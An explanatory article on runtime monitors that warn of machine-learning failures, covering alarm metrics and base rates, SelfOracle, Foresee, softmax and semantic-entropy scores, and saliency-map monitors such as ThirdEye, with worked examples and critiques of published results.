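# Can a model's explanations and internal signals warn of its own failures?

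## What a failure monitor does and how it is judged

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a machine-learning model in use and raises an alarm when a failure looks likely. Engineers build them for models that find pedestrians in a car's camera feed, locate the runway for a landing aircraft, answer questions, or work through long tasks with software tools. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes robots that respond to an alarm by handing control to a human operator or to a less capable but safer system, or by switching to a fail-safe mode.

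Monitors are needed because a model's predictions can't be checked against known answers once it is in use. Developers test the model before release on examples that people have already labeled, but after release nobody has marked where the pedestrians are in each new street scene. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, contrast this with ordinary software checking, where a program can often read the state of a system and compare it with a rule. A monitor for a vision model has to infer errors indirectly. It can compare the prediction with another sensor, test it against physics, or look for objects that vanish between one video frame and the next. Those checks also work on software without a neural network, but a neural network lets the monitor inspect the internal numbers that produced the decision as well. Ferreira,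 Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, surveyed methods of all these kinds and found the experimental results too contradictory to settle which ones work.

### From signal to alarm

Every monitor starts from a signal. A black-box signal uses only the model's inputs and outputs, such as an oddly dark photograph or an answer that the model gives with low confidence. An internal signal comes from inside the network, most often from its hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds at each layer while it processes an input. An explanation-based signal comes from something meant to explain the output, such as a picture of which pixels influenced it or the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. These categories overlap slightly, since computing a picture of influential pixels usually takes access to the network's internals.

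EASA, the European aviation safety agency, divides the field in a similar way. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), its guidance lists three things to monitor: the input, the output and the "situation representation", which is the model's internal picture of the scene. The paper argues that engineers have established methods for monitoring the input and the output, but not the internal picture. Its example of this gap is an image that looks normal and yields a confident prediction, even though the features the network normally relies on never became active.

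The monitor reduces its signal to a score, a single number that should be higher when failure is more likely, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, study language models that get stuck repeating themselves. To choose the threshold, the researchers run the monitor on labelled responses set aside for this purpose and pick the lowest value at which no more than a fixed share of the healthy responses, such as 5%, sets off an alarm. They then evaluate the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold. When a missed failure would be worse than a false alarm, they suggest fixing the share of missed failures instead.

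That 5% is a share of responses, which makes it much stricter than it sounds. A monitor that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long response has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In the experiments of De Negri and colleagues, random alarms could flag only about one token in ten thousand before they reached the 5% limit.

"Failure" needs a definition too. A misread digit is plainly wrong, but a predicted steering angle is always off by some amount, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that somebody must decide how far off counts as failing. Errors also differ in their consequences. For example, a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive just as it would have if it had recognized the tree.

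### Strange inputs, present errors and coming errors

A monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data, errors the model has just made, or errors it has yet to make. Good performance on one of these tasks transfers poorly to the others, though researchers often treat them as the same task.

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data, on the reasonable assumption that networks do worse on them. But a network can still answer many of these inputs correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the photographs in a standard image collection and found a setting that lowered the network's accuracy by 13 percentage points but still left it right on 80% of them. A monitor that rejected all those photographs as out-of-distribution would mostly discard correct answers. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary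 images, which such a monitor would miss.

To measure how many errors a detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one, which always identifies images from outside the original dataset. They tested it in 54 set-ups. It did best on images of things the network had never learned to name, where every answer the network gave was wrong, but even there it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on blurred or brightened images and on images altered to fool the network. They conclude that a monitor should be judged only by whether it rejects wrong predictions.

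Monitors should aim to detect errors directly, but this is not easy. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared monitoring approaches on a network that finds runways in synthetic landing images. One monitor checked only simple image properties such as brightness. Another compared values from the network's last layer before the output with those from past correct detections. On clean images, each caught about a fifth of the errors, but the last-layer monitor rejected fewer than half as many correct predictions. When mild random noise was added, the image-property monitor rejected nearly every image, although the network still handled 68% of them correctly, and the last-layer monitor caught only about an eighth of the errors.

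A monitor can still catch an error in time after the network has made it. For example, if the network outputs a wrong outline of the runway, the monitor can flag it before the aircraft acts on it.

Research on predicting failures predates today's neural networks. *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2012) defines online failure prediction as identifying situations that will probably evolve into a failure. A typical symptom is free memory shrinking on a computer with a memory leak. An alarm needs lead time, meaning enough time between the alarm and the failure for somebody to act. *Measuring lead times for failure prediction* (Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues, 2021) measures from an earlier point, when the underlying fault occurs, so the lead time has to cover the prediction as well as the action. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor for agents, which are language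 models that carry out many-step tasks with tools. The monitor warns of failure based on the part of the run completed so far.

De Negri and colleagues show that a test can easily fail to distinguish detecting a failure from anticipating it. In the failures they study, a language model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it hits its length limit. A rule that only flags responses at the limit separates failed responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it never gives a warning, because the loop has already filled the response by the time the rule fires. Monitors that read hidden states separated the two about equally well, and on two of the three models most of their first alarms came before the loop began. De Negri and colleagues date the loop from its first token, when no repetition is visible yet. A later starting point would reclassify some detections as warnings.

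### Counting the alarms

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and fails on 1% of them, which makes 100 failures and 9,900 successes. Its monitor catches 80 of the failures. It also goes off on 5% of the successes, which adds 495 alarms. Three numbers describe this result:

- Recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches, here 80%.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm, here 5%.
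- Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

So roughly six alarms in seven are false. Accuracy, the share of all cases the monitor gets right, does not reflect this. The monitor is about 95% accurate, while one that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

The monitor is not broken. False alarms swamp the true ones because successes outnumber failures 99 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is still a lot of cases. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula, in which π stands for the base rate, the share of cases that fail:

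$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Here is the same monitor, with its 80% recall and 5% false alarm rate, on 10,000 cases at different base rates:

| Share of cases that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
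| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The top row applies when a developer tests on equal numbers of failures and successes, but the operator's conditions may match one of the bottom two rows.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. Plotting recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC. The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the monitor in the example had only two scores, alarm and no alarm, its AUROC would be 0.875, even though its precision is only 14%.

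The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because each comparison takes one failure and one success however rare failures are. This makes it useful for comparing monitors across test sets with different failure rates, but it is of little use for predicting what an operator will face. The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, does depend on the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits this contrast to earlier work by Saito and Rehmsmeier. In the example, a monitor guessing at random would have a precision of about 1% at any recall. Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under this curve to AUROC when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

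Real monitors can also rank cases well but perform poorly as alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor for language-model agents. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset, but with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 64% of the cases it should have flagged, below the study's preset requirement of 80%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a detector for agents that quit a task early without an error message. At a 10% false alarm rate, 25% of its alarms would be correct if one run in twenty fails, and 6% if one in a hundred does.

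How much false alarms matter depends on what the alarm triggers. In the example, a reviewer who opens all 575 flagged cases finds 80 failures, where 575 cases drawn at random would contain about six. The monitor is useful for that purpose, but a car that braked hard at each of the 495 false alarms would be undrivable. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using their detector to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. False alarms were a bigger problem in the runway study, where three monitors together caught about half of the network's errors but also rejected sound predictions on 31% of all the images. Dario and colleagues judge such losses too high for safety-critical use.

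### What a good score can mean

A monitor's good scores can support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the signal tends to be higher when the model fails. An AUROC reliably above 0.5 establishes this for the data at hand, but a predictor can achieve that without using any information about the run itself. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) scored agent runs using only how often the agent fails at each task. The AUROC reached 0.945 over a mixture of tasks, but was 0.5, no better than chance, between failed and successful attempts at the same task.

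A stronger claim is that the signal adds to what was already known. This incremental value depends on what other information engineers have. Naagarajan and Streif found that the length of an agent's transcript alone gave an AUROC of 0.640, and a count of its steps gave 0.716. Their score from hidden states reached 0.787. When they statistically removed whatever transcript length could predict, the hidden-state score's AUROC fell to 0.679, so the internal signal partly reflected length but also carried other information. Step count would be a harder test than length because its AUROC is higher.

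The strongest claim about a failure monitor is that its signal reflects part of the process that causes the error. Even highly accurate predictions cannot show this on their own. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the error disappears.

A useful warning must add information, but the signal behind it need not cause the failure. Sailors relied on barometers because the readings helped them predict storms better than looking at the sky alone, even though changing a reading would not prevent a storm. The same barometer, working equally well, is worth much less on a ship that already receives a good forecast.

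Causes matter when somebody wants to repair the model or use the monitor in new conditions. A barometer's reading falls when it is carried up a mountain, even in clear weather, because altitude also lowers the pressure. A monitor fitted to one kind of task can go wrong in the same way on another, when something other than failure changes its signal.

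## Monitors that see only inputs and outputs

SelfOracle is a runtime monitor for self-driving cars that uses only the camera images. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it as an out-of-distribution detector, so it flags unfamiliar scenes rather than driving errors themselves. It needs no recordings of crashes, which helps because nobody can collect a representative set in advance.

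### Unfamiliar images on the road

The main part of SelfOracle is an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The researchers trained it on images from normal driving. The list is far too short to hold every pixel, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in those images, such as where the edges of the road usually run. It rebuilds images without these regularities badly. SelfOracle turns this into an alarm as follows:

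1. It computes the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′. For an image with width W, height H and C color channels, this is

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{c,i,j}-x'_{c,i,j}\right)^2$$

2. Before the monitor goes into use, the researchers collect these errors from normal driving and fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a lopsided bell curve that allows only positive values. It suits the purpose because squared pixel errors, added together, roughly follow such a curve.
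3. They set the threshold at the curve's 95th percentile, so that about 5% of normal images should exceed it.
4. On the road, SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames, so that a single odd frame doesn't set it off, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

On one dataset, the fitted curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392. That gives an average error of 15/392, or about 0.038, and a threshold of about 0.056. Accepting false alarms on only 1% of normal images would raise the threshold to about 0.065.

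Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator with three steering networks on three tracks. They added darkness, rain, snow and fog, and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. With the 95th-percentile threshold and the autoencoder that caught the most failures, SelfOracle caught 405 of 526 failures (77%) and had an AUROC of 0.92, but it also raised 1,027 false alarms, so its precision was only 28%.

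In normal conditions the false alarm rate was 4.6%, close to the intended 5%. In the altered conditions it was 12%, because many scenes were strange enough to trigger an alarm but didn't make the car crash. The threshold keeps false alarms near 5% only in conditions like those in the training images, but a monitor is most needed when conditions change.

SelfOracle did almost as well when the researchers asked for a warning about six seconds ahead. They suspect this is partly because bad weather builds up gradually in the simulator, so the images look odd long before anything goes wrong. If so, the alarms tracked the weather more than the approach of a particular crash.

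SelfOracle also has a limitation that no choice of threshold can fix. Its score depends only on the image and the autoencoder, not on the steering network. On a sunny, familiar road, a well-trained network and a badly trained one would get the same score for the same image. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) argue in *ThirdEye* that black-box driving monitors in general can't catch failures caused by poor training or bugs in the model. A faulty network may eventually steer the car somewhere the camera images are unusual, but by then there may be little time to act. Stocco and colleagues' alternative uses saliency maps and caught more failures than SelfOracle in their tests.

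### Forecasting from motion

A street can also look ordinary when another car is about to cross the self-driving car's path. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that ignores images and uses speed, turning rate, position and the distance to other road users. It first finds vehicles that come within 10 meters of the car and pedestrians that come within 50 meters, and picks out those that cross its path. For the others, it varies the car's speed and turning rate slightly and checks whether any resulting path comes within 2 meters of them. It then ranks the moments in the drive by how likely a collision seems.

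Foresee is a tool for testing driving software before release. It takes a simulated drive that ended without a crash and cuts out a short clip around each of the riskiest moments. It then reruns each clip with a small change, such as a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle, and counts the collisions.

To compare forecasting methods, the researchers used SelfOracle to choose the moments and kept the rest of the tool the same. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive, Foresee's choices led to 122 collisions, SelfOracle's to 88 and random choices to 53. Most of Foresee's lead over SelfOracle came from one of the two driving systems, InterFuser, where it found 94 collisions to SelfOracle's 65. On the other, Transfuser, Foresee found 28, SelfOracle 23 and random choices 21. An exhaustive search that tried every second of the InterFuser drives found 233 collisions, far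 more than Foresee's 94.

The result supports the idea that motion can reveal dangers that don't make an image look unusual, but it doesn't show that Foresee would make a better live monitor than SelfOracle. Foresee works on a recorded drive, so it can look up when each vehicle came closest, and the simulator gives it exact positions. SelfOracle was also at a disadvantage because the comparison used clear weather on a map that its autoencoder had trained on, so little in the images differed from its training data.

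### Scores from output probabilities

Neither SelfOracle nor Foresee uses the driving network's output as a measure of confidence. The steering networks in the SelfOracle tests output only an angle, which carries no indication of how reliable it is. A classifier is more helpful, because it outputs a probability for every class it knows. It first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores, written z, into probabilities that add up to 1:

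$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three common warning scores come almost free with this calculation:

- Maximum probability is the largest of the p values. A low value is a warning.
- Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes: $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and a high value is a warning.
- Energy uses the raw scores directly: $E = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Familiar inputs tend to have more negative energy, as *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) explains, so a value closer to zero is a warning.

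Suppose a network sorts photographs into pedestrians, cyclists and street signs, and gives three photographs these raw scores:

| Photograph | Raw scores | Maximum probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a clearly visible pedestrian | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98 | 0.11 | −8.02 |
| B: a pedestrian half hidden by a bicycle | 5, 4.5, 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −5.50 |
| C: a mailbox | 4, 0, −2 | 0.98 | 0.11 | −4.02 |

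All three scores mark B as riskier than A. But the mailbox (C) gets exactly the same probabilities as the clear pedestrian (A), because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, and those are the same for both. Energy also depends on how large the raw scores are, so it ranks C as the most suspicious.

Real networks make mistakes like the one on the mailbox. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it gave some digit a probability above 0.95.

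These scores can be overconfident and still useful, since a monitor only needs wrong answers to score worse than right ones. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class classifier's maximum probability averaged 98.1% on a sample where its accuracy was 92.4%. Maximum probability still separated errors from correct answers better than a measure of how far each image's internal features lay from familiar ones. Entropy put the predictions in almost exactly the same order as maximum probability, so using both would add little. Adding the feature distance made error detection worse.

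### Simple scores against elaborate ones

Researchers have proposed many replacements for maximum probability, but for years separate communities tested them with different measures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from four of these communities in one benchmark. Its images included wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. For each method, the researchers measured the error rate among the predictions the monitor let through, averaged over all thresholds.

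None of the published alternatives beat maximum probability across this range. Some did well on one dataset and badly on another. ConfidNet, for instance, adds a small network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class. It cut the average error rate from 1.0% to 0.5% on tissue slides, but raised the rate from 6.2% to 14.3% on wildlife photographs. The main exception was new classes, especially ones very different from the training data. Methods based on the size of the raw scores often did better there, as energy does with the mailbox.

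Jaeger and colleagues also found that researchers may have accidentally understated how well the simple maximum-probability score works. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so many probabilities very close to 1 get rounded to exactly 1, and the monitor can no longer rank them. For one highly accurate network, the AUROC of maximum probability was 0.95 with high-precision numbers and 0.86 at the usual precision. A new method could therefore score above 0.86 without being any better than maximum probability computed at high precision.

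Another way to test a prediction is to alter the image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, did this with six mild alterations, including a small rotation, blur and image compression. On clean images, the resulting score was worse on average at detecting errors than maximum probability in every family of models they tried. For one group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

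They also explain why the extra work brings so little. A prediction can flip only if the alteration moves the raw scores far enough to close the gap γ between the highest score and the runner-up. If Δ is the list of changes in the raw scores, a flip requires

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Photograph A has a gap of 4, so a flip needs a change of at least 2.8. Photograph B has a gap of 0.5 and can flip after a change of 0.35. But anyone can read the gap from the original output without altering the image at all. The alterations add information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same gap, and on clean images they hardly do. Among predictions with similar gaps, the amount of movement separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

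The test was worthwhile when something had corrupted the confidence itself, as with noisy images or images that an attacker had subtly changed to fool the network. At one strength of attack, it distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for maximum probability. A value below 0.5 means that the network tended to be *more* confident on the attacked images. An attacker who knows about the test can get around it, though far fewer attacks then succeed.

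### Agreement between sampled answers

Probabilities are harder to use with language models, which don't choose from a fixed list of classes. They produce an answer token by token, and each token has a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the exact wording, which tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. Averaging over the tokens reduces the effect of length, but the same meaning can still be worded in many ways, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes. A model may give a fact a high total probability but split it among a dozen phrasings.

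Semantic entropy addresses this by measuring the spread over meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a second language model judges. The monitor then computes the entropy over the groups:

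$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers that fall in group c. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when nothing else from the model is available.

For example, suppose somebody asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, and it gives five answers:

- "St. Louis."
- "The 1904 Games took place in St. Louis."
- "St. Louis was the host city."
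- "Chicago."
- "It was London."

The five answers are all worded differently, so an entropy over wordings would be ln 5, or 1.61, the maximum for five answers. Grouping the answers by meaning gives St. Louis a share of 0.6 and the other two cities 0.2 each. The semantic entropy is therefore −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.95. If all five answers had named St. Louis in different words, the entropy over wordings would still be 1.61, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

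Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the wordings. They also applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether fresh answers to those questions agreed.

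The grouping can cause false alarms. This happened with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in different groups.

Later work supports the general approach, if not this particular formula. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, math and programming tasks. Deg and EigV, which measure agreement between sampled answers, did best overall. Both start from the similarity of each pair of answers, so they don't need to classify "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the same answer or different ones. The ranking of methods still varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

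Repeated runs thus seem to be more useful for language models than for image classifiers. This makes sense because an image classifier already outputs a probability for each possible answer, while a language model outputs probabilities for tokens, and sampling is a way to estimate how likely each full answer is.

### Confident and consistent errors

If all five answers in the Olympics example had named Chicago, the semantic entropy would also have been 0. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets arbitrary errors, where the model gives a different answer each time, and that it doesn't help when a model has learned something false and repeats it.

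*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, with five sampled answers per question. Wrong answers had slightly higher semantic entropy than right ones on average, but semantic entropy distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.58.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples, depending on the model and the questions, but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is mostly worse than guessing. This low score was almost inevitable because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation, while correct answers sometimes vary. But they did not use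 the answer's probability to select errors, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

Using larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Those models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones. If it does, checking whether samples agree will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

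One remedy is to consult a different model. A larger model from another family consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made self-consistent errors. This approach requires a second model with different weaknesses, and someone still has to decide which model to believe when they disagree.

Another approach is to look for information that never reaches the output. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that maximum probability is a single number, so two images can have very different internal features in the network and still get the same value. They combined maximum probability with a measure of how typical those features are for the predicted class. Across 385 tests on shifted data, the combination did at least as well as maximum probability alone in 382, with the largest gains where maximum probability had worked poorly.

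In experiments by Tan and colleagues, probes that read a language model's hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors than on others, but they still reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same set of questions. The comparison with semantic entropy isn't quite even, because the probes learned from labeled errors, which semantic entropy doesn't need. Still, the hidden states held some information about these errors that agreement between the answers did not provide.

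## Saliency maps as warnings in driving systems

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel of an image influences a network's output. Developers mostly use these maps after the fact, for example to check whether a steering network was following the lane markings or the shadow of a tree. The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) lists monitoring as one of five ways explanations could make self-driving cars safer. Saliency maps could help with monitoring if a network relies on unusual parts of the image when it is about to steer badly, and if the map reveals this while there is still time to act.

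Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a separate network, the error predictor, to estimate a steering network's mistakes from its saliency maps. They trained the steering network, PilotNet, on 54,000 images from one front camera to turn each image into a steering wheel angle. They made a map for each image with VisualBackProp, which combines the activity of the network's image-processing layers and highlights the regions where all of them respond strongly. The error predictor learned to estimate the difference between PilotNet's angle and the correct one. Since an accurate network makes too few mistakes to learn from, they used a weakly trained PilotNet to produce the examples.

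They counted a steering error above 5 degrees as unsafe. For comparison, they also trained an error predictor on the camera images themselves:

| Steering wheel angle | Unsafe errors caught from saliency maps | Unsafe errors caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped a lot on fairly straight roads and not at all in the sharpest turns. But Mohseni and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. An error predictor that predicts larger errors overall will catch more of the unsafe ones, so the predictor that caught 42% of them might also have raised many more false alarms than the one that caught 18%.

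Once PilotNet is trained, its saliency map depends only on the camera image. So even if the advantage is real, an error predictor with enough data could learn from the images everything it could learn from the maps. The maps may just make learning easier when data are scarce, by removing scenery that doesn't affect the steering. The error predictor also estimates PilotNet's error on the current image, so it detects a present error and doesn't forecast a later one.

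### How ThirdEye scores a map

Stocco and colleagues designed ThirdEye to forecast failures from the saliency maps of DAVE-2, NVIDIA's lane-keeping network, which outputs a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees. ThirdEye needs no examples of bad steering because it learns only what the maps look like in normal driving. In their tests, it caught more failures than SelfOracle.

The maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the steering angle f would change if a pixel of the image x changed slightly:

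$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Gradients tend to be noisy. Two images that look identical to a person can produce quite different maps. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding random specks to the image, computing the map, and averaging over many repetitions:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

Here ε is the random noise, and ThirdEye uses n = 20 noisy copies of each image. It then reduces the map to a single number. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways to do this:

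- Average intensity is the mean of all the values in the map. They expected influence to concentrate on the lane edges in normal driving, and to become fainter and more scattered before a failure.
- Frame change is the average difference between one frame's map and the next. Maps that keep changing might mean that the network is unsure.
- Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder like SelfOracle's, except that it learns to rebuild saliency maps instead of camera images. A map that it rebuilds badly is unusual.

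ThirdEye groups these scores into short windows and keeps either the highest or the mean score in each. As in SelfOracle, the threshold is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution fitted to scores from normal driving.

### What the scores ignore

The appeal of a saliency map is that it shows *where* the influential pixels are. Average intensity throws this away, because shuffling all the pixels of a map would leave the average unchanged. As published, the formula for frame change has the same problem. If h̄ is the average intensity of a map with width W, height H and C color channels, then

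$$\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(h_t[i,j,c]-h_{t-1}[i,j,c]\right) = \bar h_t - \bar h_{t-1}$$

The average of the changes is just the change in the average. Suppose a map has only four pixels, and between two frames all the influence moves from the lane lines to the scenery:

| | Left lane line | Right lane line | Trees | Sky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier frame | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
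| Later frame | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Change | −6 | −6 | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Change, ignoring signs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

This is exactly the sort of shift that ThirdEye should notice, and the published formula gives it a score of 0.

The program may not have followed the formula, though. Stocco and colleagues describe the scores as strictly positive, which is why they chose a gamma distribution. Signed changes can't all be positive, since average intensity must sometimes fall. So the program probably took absolute values somewhere, although the formula in their conference slides doesn't include them either. If it took the absolute value of each pixel's change, frame change would be 6 in the example and would reflect the shift. If it took only the absolute value of the final average, the score would still be 0.

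It is similarly unclear what average intensity measures. ThirdEye took its SmoothGrad code from the tf-keras-vis software library, which by default ignores the signs of the gradients and rescales each map to a common range. After rescaling, a map with one very bright spot has a low average, while an evenly lit map has a high one. With the default settings, average intensity would therefore measure how widely the influence is spread, regardless of its overall strength. This would explain why ThirdEye raises an alarm when the average is high, even though the researchers expected fainter maps before a failure.

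Of ThirdEye's three scores, only reconstruction error depends on location in the saliency map under every interpretation. An alarm from either of the other two might not mean that the network was relying on the trees instead of the road.

### The test against SelfOracle

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity driving simulator, with the car at a constant 30 miles per hour. A failure meant leaving the track. They recorded 71 laps with 349 failures, in three groups:

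- Extreme weather: 21 laps with rain, snow, fog or darkness, some of them combined, with large changes in lighting.
- Moderate weather: 30 laps with rain, snow or fog at intensities from 10% to 100%, but without the change in lighting.
- Damaged models: 20 laps in sunny weather. A tool called DeepCrime had deliberately introduced typical developers' mistakes into the steering network, such as wrongly labeled training data. The researchers left out models that failed consistently.

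For each failure, they checked whether the monitor had raised an alarm in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds beforehand. Three seconds is about 40 meters at that speed, which earlier work in the simulator considered enough to avoid a failure. The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over the three distances, with each monitor using the highest score in the window:

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Damaged models | Average |
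|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average intensity | 39%, 90% | 44%, 78% | 82%, 100% | 55%, 89% |
| ThirdEye, frame change | 30%, 100% | 34%, 96% | 69%, 100% | 44%, 99% |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 27%, 89% | 34%, 98% | 69%, 100% | 44%, 96% |
| SelfOracle | 23%, 87% | 23%, 98% | 48%, 74% | 31%, 86% |

Frame change caught 99% of failures on average, compared with 86% for SelfOracle, and a larger share of its alarms were correct. Most of the difference in recall comes from the damaged models. In moderate weather, SelfOracle caught slightly more failures than frame change, but with lower precision. Average intensity had the best precision in every group, even though it ignores location and frame change uses it.

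The rule for combining scores within a window mattered as much as the choice of monitor. With the mean instead of the maximum, the frame-change monitor caught only 67% of failures, fewer than SelfOracle caught with the maximum. SelfOracle's original tests used the mean.

Stocco and colleagues also report an F3 score, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall much more weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

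By this measure, ThirdEye's frame change averaged 85% and SelfOracle 57%, which the paper presents as a 49% improvement. One of the figures behind SelfOracle's average appears to be wrong. The paper gives SelfOracle an F3 of 33% in extreme weather, but its precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of about 68%. With that value, SelfOracle's average would be about 69% and ThirdEye's improvement about 24%.

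### A bad model or a coming failure?

ThirdEye's perfect recall on damaged models is its most impressive result and the hardest to interpret. The alarm threshold came from sunny laps driven by the undamaged network, but a damaged network may produce unusual maps all the time, even when it is driving well. The alarm would then catch every failure simply because it never switched off.

Recall hardly changed between one and three seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues' explanation is that cars with damaged models always have a relatively high level of internal uncertainty, which ultimately causes a failure. If that is right, ThirdEye may have detected that the model was bad without giving any indication of when the car would leave the road.

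The damaged models also drove very badly. They account for about two-thirds of the 349 failures on only 20 laps, so they left the track 11 or 12 times per lap on average. A developer would find this out from one test lap without a monitor.

Some evidence on the other side comes from an example in which a damaged model misses a right-hand bend and drives straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spikes a few seconds earlier, which suggests that it had been lower before. SelfOracle's score crosses its threshold only once the car has left the track. But this is a single failure, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

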